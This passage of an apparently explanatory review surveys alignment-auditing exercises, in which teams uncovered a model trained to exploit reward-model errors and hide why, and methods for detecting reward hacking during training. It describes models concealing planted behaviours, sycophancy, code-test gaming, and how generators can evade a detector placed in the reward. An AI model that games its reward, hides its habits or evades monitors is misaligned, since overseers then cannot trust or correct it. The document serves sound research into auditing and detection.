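| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Hours elapsed | Total working hours |
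|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | An internal feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Odd behaviours, then an internal feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no feature tools | Leading prompts, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Failed | 14+ | 70+ |

The hours run until each team discovered the invented documents, after which the full list was easy to compile.

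Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features. An auditor works out what a feature represents by reading the training texts that activate it most. Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features it activated. After almost 200, he found one whose top texts were the invented documents.

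Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its oddities, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers. It then put the whole list into one prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt led the team to the documents.

Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The team's opening was a supposedly private note that broke off after "I should remember not to mention". Among hundreds of completions, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the data for those words when a lucky search for "Carlos Mendoza", a name from one of the model's outputs, found the invented documents. The model that wrote those documents had used the name repeatedly.

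These times are a poor guide to how long such an audit takes. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single group of ten. The organisers split it after one member found the answer before most of his colleagues in California were awake. His 90 minutes are the best result among ten people. Before the exercise, a researcher with the same kind of access spent nine hours on an earlier version of the model and failed.

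### What search, probing and internal features contributed

Marks and colleagues later tested the methods separately. By then they knew the answer, so they could show that a query works but not that a blind auditor would have thought of it.

Searching the training data was surprisingly effective. One in seven texts containing "reward hack" was an invented document, compared with one in 10,000 overall. Among texts containing both "movie" and "recommend", fewer than one in 400 were invented. A search by meaning, which compares embeddings, did better. With Team 1's sentence as the query, an invented document ranked 20th, so a small embedding model could have replaced the sparse autoencoder that produced the fastest result.

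The features had one advantage over search, which requires an auditor to describe the problem. Every query about the poem habit failed. But when the model processed a poem with the extra stanza, a feature for reward models' errors ranked 51st out of a million. An auditor could read that far down the list without a theory of the cause. The researchers got this result with an autoencoder they trained after the exercise, which was better than the ones the teams had used.

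Probing the model's behaviour produced the clues needed for a search. With Team 3's opening, 11% of completions mentioned reward models or training on human feedback, and 16% described specific habits. Marks and colleagues also had the model continue plain text about "the assistant" outside the chat format, where its training in secrecy applied less directly. These continuations revealed the cause in 11.4% of 500 samples. The rate was 1.2% when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation.

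Team 4 had only this kind of evidence and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, for instance when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But without the data, it couldn't rule out that the developer had trained each odd habit directly. The audit was possible in principle, because the model would have described the errors in detail to anyone who asked about the Oxford study.

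Access to the data probably mattered more than access to the weights. Team 3 had the weights but, like Team 4, used only prompts and answers before it searched the data. But this compares only two teams, made up of different people, and Team 4 had one day for the second part of the task while the others were allowed two.

### Repeating the exercise without human teams

A human team can attempt the audit only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same audit to a language model with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. Its success rate was 13% for single runs and 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs.

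Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with training on pairs of answers, one exploiting more errors than the other. The new model also exploited held-out errors. Training the model to keep its secret worked better than it had for the original, and having it continue plain text or write the user's turns almost never revealed the cause. An outside team limited to prompts would have had even less evidence than Team 4.

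One internal feature still activated wherever the model exploited an error, whether by quoting a country's population or by writing "31.0 days". The autoencoder had not been trained on the invented documents, so this kind of inspection may work without a specially trained autoencoder. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind audit to test whether anyone would notice it.

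Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later built a larger test set, *AuditBench*, by training 14 behaviours into 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours concern tone, such as constant flattery or enthusiasm that grows as a conversation goes on. Others include inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. All were also trained, either weakly or strongly, not to reveal it.

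Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
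| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the first three tools did no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the auditor never used it. Steering toward honesty did harm, partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have.

The auditor also missed one model's growing enthusiasm, mistaking it for flattery even though Petri's reports described the pattern directly. An auditor of style could easily make the same mistake, since many habits of tone look alike in a short summary. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 may do better.

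The auditor's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, but in 22.2% on models that had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger secrecy training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

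### How far planted faults resemble ordinary gaming

When gaming arises in ordinary training, an auditor usually has no document about the judge's error to find. The goblin habit arose unplanned, through reward, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's training data described it. Questioning the generator may not help either. Prefilling can bring out a fact that a model learned from text, but a generator that drifted toward ominous stories because they scored well may never have learned any text explaining the cause. In that case, the explanation that Team 4 couldn't rule out, that each habit was trained directly, would be correct.

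Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may have made their exercise unrealistically easy, and Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models give a measure of this effect. With the weaker secrecy training, tools that inspect a model's internals averaged 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and about 34% on those that had learned from demonstrations. A model that learns gaming through reward alone is more like the second group, because its training contains no statement of the habit.

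The way developers plant a fault can also make it easier to find. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) compares fine-tuned models with their originals and reports that the behavioural changes are concentrated in one dominant direction of the weight changes. A long training run with many different rewards may not concentrate them in this way. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that findings are more likely to carry over when a test model acquires its fault in a way that could plausibly happen in practice.

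The auditors also knew that there was a fault. The instructions stated that the organisers believed they knew the correct answer, and in *AuditBench* a wrong guess carries no penalty. Neither exercise shows how often an auditor would accuse a model that had no fault. Anthropic addressed this in a later blind audit by asking the auditor to distinguish three models trained to sabotage work from two ordinary ones.

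In other respects, planted faults are harder to find than ordinary gaming. Unlike the audited model, the generator that kept mentioning goblins was not trained to conceal its habit, and users could see it in the answers. The developer of a style judge also has the judge and the score of every output. Marks and colleagues' teams had no judge to test, and their sample held only the top-scoring quarter of the outputs from reinforcement learning. They therefore couldn't compare high- and low-scoring outputs for the same task, which is how OpenAI found its faulty reward, or edit a feature and score the text again. Their success rates could overstate or understate how often auditors would find ordinary gaming.

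Building such models is most justified when the aim is to compare auditing methods. If an auditor finds nothing in a deployed model, either the model is sound or the audit failed, and only a planted fault makes it possible to tell which. Because the fault was known, researchers could also discover that a search that took few resources could match the fastest team, and that tools that surface good evidence may still not help the auditor. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that methods from the original exercise have since informed audits of production models.

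A closer test for judges of style would still have a known answer but would omit the documents. A developer could edit a judge's training pairs to favor an arbitrary feature, such as stories usually winning when their characters appear in alphabetical order, and then train a generator against that judge with no other hint about the feature. Blind teams would receive the judge, the generator, all the scored outputs, and a second generator trained against a judge without the edit. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also planted biases in a reward model, but did not train a generator against it.

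## Automatic detection of gaming during a training run

An audit of a finished model comes too late to correct the training run that produced it. A developer who notices gaming midway can stop, return to an earlier copy of the generator and repair the judge. The curves for reward and KL distance don't reveal over-optimisation. Outside evaluation would, but according to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers often skip it or leave it until the end.

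Three studies from 2026 try to automate the search for gaming. They rely on outside ratings of every saved copy of the model, a language model that reads the training logs, and a detector trained in advance.

### Comparing each checkpoint with the one before

In *When RLHF Fails* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Abahana (2026) tracked a small training pipeline across checkpoints, or saved copies of the generator. The generators were about the size of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, and answered 64 prompts from a public collection. A reward model supplied the training reward, and two outside judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The results concern helpfulness, but the same method would work with ratings of style.

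For each prompt, Abahana compared the answers from two successive checkpoints and classified the transition by how the reward and Claude's rating had moved:

| Class | Name in the paper | Reward | Claude's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Stable alignment | up | up |
| Gaming | Reward hacking | up | down |
| Joint decline | Optimization collapse | down | down |
| Lagging reward | Proxy under-alignment | down | up |
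| No change | Conservative stagnation | same | same |
| Mixed | Mixed or ambiguous | only one of the two moves | only one of the two moves |

"Optimization collapse" here does not refer to a loss of variety. A separate label, "evaluator gaming", applies to any transition in which the two outside judges' ratings move in opposite directions, even if the transition already has a class.

Most of the runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO is based. Two of them also subtracted a penalty, weighted by λ, from the reward when the reward model's score was uncertain. The last row of the table covers reference models that had learned from preference pairs or by copying example answers.

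| Training method | Improvement | Gaming | Joint decline | Lagging reward | No change | Mixed | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no KL penalty | 26 | 37 | 27 | 30 | 10 | 126 | 14.5% |
| Same, uncertainty penalty λ = 0.1 | 27 | 29 | 21 | 28 | 27 | 124 | 11.3% |
| Same, uncertainty penalty λ = 0.5 | 19 | 28 | 28 | 27 | 10 | 144 | 10.9% |
| PPO, β = 0.001 | 20 | 19 | 10 | 19 | 72 | 116 | 7.4% |
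| PPO, β = 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 99 | 22 | 0.8% |
| PPO, β = 0.01 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 67 | 50 | 0.8% |
| PPO, β = 0.03 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 45 | 48 | 9.4% |
| Reference models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 418 | 94 | 0% |

Gaming was most common without a KL penalty, as one would expect, but it was far more common with the strongest penalty than with the next two strongest. Abahana did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, so it is impossible to say whether the penalty caused these differences.

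Chance could account for much of the pattern. In the run without a KL penalty, both the reward and Claude's rating changed in 120 transitions. If each had moved up or down at random, about 30 would have fallen into each of the first four classes. The actual counts were 26, 37, 27 and 30, and chance would produce a spread at least this uneven about half the time. Abahana also concludes that gaming concentrates on particular prompts, because 38 of the 64 had more than one gamed transition, but scattering the 127 gamed transitions over the prompts at random would also leave about 38 with more than one.

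Some of the transitions are clearly real failures. In one answer about tax software, the reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198 while the outside ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4, because the later answer recommended made-up products such as "UberTax". But the classification treats a fall from 7 to 6 in a single rating the same way. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, the number of gamed transitions fell from 127 to 86. A developer could choose this threshold by having the judges rate the same answers several times and measuring how much their ratings vary.

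The method's main advantage over a plotted average is that it keeps each prompt separate. If half of the answers improve and the other half get worse, the average may not move. In three of 12 settings, some individual prompts showed gaming when the averages did not, but noise in the ratings would also produce this result.

### When the outside judges disagree

The two judges' average ratings moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 checkpoint transitions. Most of these opposing movements were tiny, and averages almost never stay exactly the same. Counting only movements larger than 0.05 points left five disagreements, and counting only those larger than 0.1 points left one.

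Four of the 14 came from the reference models. In those four cases the average reward had not changed at all, so the judges had probably rated the same answers twice and given different scores. On individual prompts, where a one-point change is common, the judges' scores moved in opposite directions in only 75 of 1,920 transitions.

Disagreement on individual prompts matters more because it can change the diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini's rating rose in 15 of the 127 gamed transitions, so Abahana would have classified these as improvements if GPT-4o-mini had been the main judge. Averaging the two ratings hides such cases, so it is better to record both and have a person read the answers where they differ.

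### Can uncertainty, drift or repetition warn in advance?

Abahana also trained a simple statistical model to predict gaming before it happened. The model used only measurements from the earlier checkpoint, including the reward, the outside ratings, the KL distance (drift), the answer's length, how often the answer repeated three-word phrases, and the reward model's uncertainty. The reward model scored each answer four times, each time with a random tenth of its final layer switched off. Its uncertainty is the standard deviation of the four scores, which should be larger for unfamiliar kinds of text.

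The model had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen gamed transition had an 82% chance of getting a higher warning score than a randomly chosen one that was not gamed. Guessing would give 50%. Of the 576 transitions in the test set, 38 were gamed. The model flagged 30 of these but also raised about 150 false alarms, so only about one warning in six was correct.

Uncertainty, drift and repetition contributed little. Higher values slightly lowered the predicted risk, the opposite of what a developer would expect. These measures overlap, so their individual weights are weak evidence about causes. A second kind of model relied more on drift but had almost the same AUC.

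The strongest predictor was a high rating from Claude at the earlier checkpoint. A low reward also raised the predicted risk. High ratings have more room to fall and low rewards have more room to rise, so the model may partly be predicting that extreme scores will return to normal. The test was also easy because the model had trained on transitions from the same prompts and runs, and over a quarter of the transitions came from reference models that never gamed the reward. A fair test would use a new training run.

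Subtracting uncertainty from the reward did not clearly help either. The share of gamed transitions fell from 14.5% to about 11%, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. A penalty five times as heavy made almost no further difference.

### What a detector's warning is worth

When gaming is rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low. Suppose a generator games its judge in 2% of its outputs, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are gamed and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound ones, so only 180 of its 670 flags, or 27%, are correct. If 20% of outputs were gamed, 82% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

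Early in a run, most flags will be false, and a developer who stops training at the first one will stop every run. The total number of flags is more useful. Without gaming, this detector would flag about 500 outputs in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 22, so 670 is a clear rise. In a single training step with 256 outputs, the expected number rises only from 13 to 17, which is easy to miss because the count varies by three or four by chance. The developer therefore has to add up the flags over many steps, and have people read some of the flagged outputs in case the rate of false alarms has changed.

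### Planting a preference in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave their detector a known answer to find by planting a preference in a judge and training generators against it. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a written rubric. The same model then checked the answer for one planted feature and returned 1 if it was present and 0 if not:

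reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature bonus

The planted features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format. All four are matters of style, although the tasks were following instructions and answering health questions. Each feature was tested on both tasks, for a total of eight runs, all using GRPO and a generator with 4 billion parameters. Gaming appeared in six runs. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the fixed format in the health task, perhaps because the generator rarely produced them there.

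To label the start of gaming, Wang and colleagues looked for the first step at which two measures passed their thresholds. One was the average gap between the reward and the rubric score, with thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means a fifth of the outputs have the feature. The other was the share of top-scoring outputs with the feature, with thresholds from 15% to 30%. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result as the label.

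Neither measure requires the rubric score to stop rising, so the label marks when the feature spreads, which may be before any loss of quality. As a check, two authors read shuffled outputs without knowing which step each came from. Wang and colleagues report that in five of the six runs, the feature was more visible after the labelled start than before it.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio in first 60 steps | Labelled start (range) | Detector's estimate |
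|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Health | Words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers before gaming began. It is 1 if the feature was equally common in both. If 10% of successful answers and 20% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.1 / 0.9) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.44. Within each task, gaming started earlier when the ratio was higher. A likely reason is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a feature that often accompanies success spreads before the generator gains much from the bonus. This result comes from only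 six runs, but it suggests that a developer should first watch the features that are already more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained generator for each feature, it produced the fixed format 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95% of the time. In training, the format spread slowly once it had started, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected this. A detector that looks for sudden jumps could miss a habit that spreads this slowly.

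The gaming made the generators worse, but some comparisons would not have shown it. On a health benchmark, the untrained generator scored 42.8 and one trained on the rubric score alone scored 47.4. The generators that exploited words and blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, so a developer who compared them only with the untrained model would have concluded that training had helped. The self-praising generator scored 36.1. On a general benchmark that uses a language model as its judge, a self-praising generator from the instruction task scored 10.5, while the one trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also gave higher scores to the planted pattern.

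### Searching the training logs

The detector in this study is a language model with tools for reading and analysing the log. It receives each output with its prompt, training step and reward, and it also receives the rubrics, but it does not see the separate rubric score or the bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones, guesses which feature has become more common, uses a program to count it, and narrows down when it began to increase sharply.

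The best version, built on Qwen3.5-plus, placed the start of gaming an average of 20 steps from the labelled start, and four of its six estimates fell within the labelled range. Its largest error, 82 steps, was for the slowly spreading format, where the labelled range spans 142 steps. A simpler monitor read the generator's reasoning at 16 points in each run and missed the gaming in all three health runs.

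Claude Code, a general coding agent, missed by 33 steps on average when it used the same language model. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to their specialised detector's more systematic search, but most of it comes from the run with words planted in the instruction task. Without that run, Claude Code's errors total 94 steps and the specialised detector's total 104.

These figures measure how accurately a detector dates gaming that did occur. The comparison covers only the six runs with gaming, so it can't measure how often the detector would flag a run without it. The two runs in which gaming never appeared would have been a good first test of this.

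Wang and colleagues report that the detector also analyzed logs from finished runs, so it could compare the beginning of a run with the end. A developer at step 150 of an ongoing run can't make that comparison. Testing the detector on logs cut off at different steps would show how soon it flags gaming, which matters more during training than identifying exactly when the gaming began.

### Training a detector against an opponent

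Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, build their detector before the real training run begins. In the first stage, a language model they call the Hacker looks for weaknesses in a frozen reward model, while a small network called the Auditor learns to recognise the results. The Auditor receives the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an output is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

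R + 0.5 · log A

where R is the reward model's score. An output with A = 0.9 costs the Hacker only 0.05, while one with A = 0.1 costs 1.15. A KL penalty keeps its outputs within the range of plausible language.

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are answers that people preferred, which Beigi and colleagues also checked against measures of the task. The Hacker's outputs are harder to label, because some of them score well by being good. A filter therefore computes

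suspicion = (1 − C) · G

G is how far the output's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures whether, in the reward model's activations, the output differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer, the preferred answer and Hacker's output score 1, 3 and 5, then G = (5 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 1. The suspicion is then 0.1 if C = 0.9 and 0.8 if C = 0.2.

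This could be a problem for style, because an excellent text written in an unusual way might also score high and differ from the preferred text in a new direction. Leaving C out would reduce this risk, and the Auditor's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.78 without it.

The Hacker and the Auditor take turns, as a generator and a co-trained judge do. After a warm-up, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker's recent outputs are escaping its detection, a rule similar to the one Wu and colleagues used for their chord discriminator. It also trains on up to 1,000 stored outputs that it had trouble detecting, so that it can still detect old tricks.

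In the second stage, a new generator trains against the same reward model with the finished Auditor, now frozen, in the reward:

reward = R · A^γ

The exponent γ is 2 for two of the tasks and 3 for code. With R = 4 and γ = 2, an output with A = 0.9 keeps 3.24 points and one with A = 0.2 keeps 0.16. The formula needs positive scores because it would raise a suspicious output's score from −2 to −0.08. Reward models trained on preference pairs have no natural zero, so a developer who copies the method may have to rescale their scores first.

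The tests covered three kinds of gaming. Sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees, and code gaming means getting past visible tests without solving the problem. These concern agreement with the user and correctness. The third, excessive length, is the closest to style. For the generator built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Judge retrained on Hacker's outputs | With Auditor |
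|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Two other generators gave similar results. The Auditor removed most of the sycophancy and extra length without losing the gains in helpfulness, which the KL penalty did not do. The Auditor also did better than a judge retrained on the same Hacker's outputs, so its advantage does not come from better examples alone. Code gaming fell by two thirds but remained nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

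The Auditor's accuracy is less certain. On sycophancy, Beigi and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine answers and missed 8.6% of gamed ones. Those error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same outputs, but the reported AUC is 0.82, and the mismatches are larger on the other two tasks. The figures presumably come from different test sets, and the Auditor may make more errors on ordinary outputs. Even at the reported error rates, if 2% of outputs were gamed, only about 22% of its flags would be correct.

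Such errors do less harm with a graded reward than with an alarm, because a false suspicion lowers one output's reward but doesn't stop the run. Genuine high-scoring answers kept about 80% of their reward on average, while gamed ones kept 5 to 7%. But the Auditor also changed the ranking of the genuine answers, and on sycophancy the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.58. For a style judge, a developer should check which genuine texts lose reward, in case the Auditor is penalizing an uncommon voice. Beigi and colleagues didn't measure the variety of outputs, so it would be sensible to add entropy and distance measures of collapse.

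Applying the method to style would also require new examples. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa (AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77), but transfer to or from code was much weaker (0.55 to 0.62). Style has no task measure to confirm that an example is genuine, so readers would have to do this. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can miss faults that come from the preference data itself. If readers consistently voted for longer stories, the Auditor may classify a story that wins by its length as genuine.

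### When the verdict becomes part of the reward

Once A multiplies the reward, the generator can get a higher reward by giving up its tricks or by switching to tricks that the Auditor fails to recognise. The Auditor is now a second, frozen judge. Beigi and colleagues expect it to keep detecting gaming because they trained it against a Hacker that was rewarded for evading it, which challenges a detector more than ordinary training does. Their low gaming rates support this for runs of the length they tested. A generator could still evade the Auditor in a longer run, or if it has habits that the Hacker never tried.

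Test accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report experiments with a coding task in which a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real monitors that were equally or more accurate.

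Training can't reinforce a detector's random errors, because nothing the model learns makes them more likely, but it can reinforce systematic ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of gamed outputs, and the 10% it misses all share some feature. Those outputs keep their full reward, so the feature spreads. By the time 80% of gamed outputs have it, the same detector catches only 20%. Retraining the detector on new outputs may close the gap, but the reward then shifts during the run, as it does with any judge trained alongside the model.

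A detector that only reports to the developer, like the one that searched the logs, avoids most of this pressure because the generator gets no reward for evading it. Some pressure returns if the developer trains many generators and keeps whichever the detector doesn't flag. A developer who includes a detector in the reward can use a different detector, kept out of the reward, to check for gaming.

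People should also read a random sample of the outputs that the first detector passed. If 2% of outputs are gamed and the detector still catches 90% of them, a sample of 500 passed outputs would contain about one gamed text. If the detector now catches only 10%, the sample would contain nine or ten.
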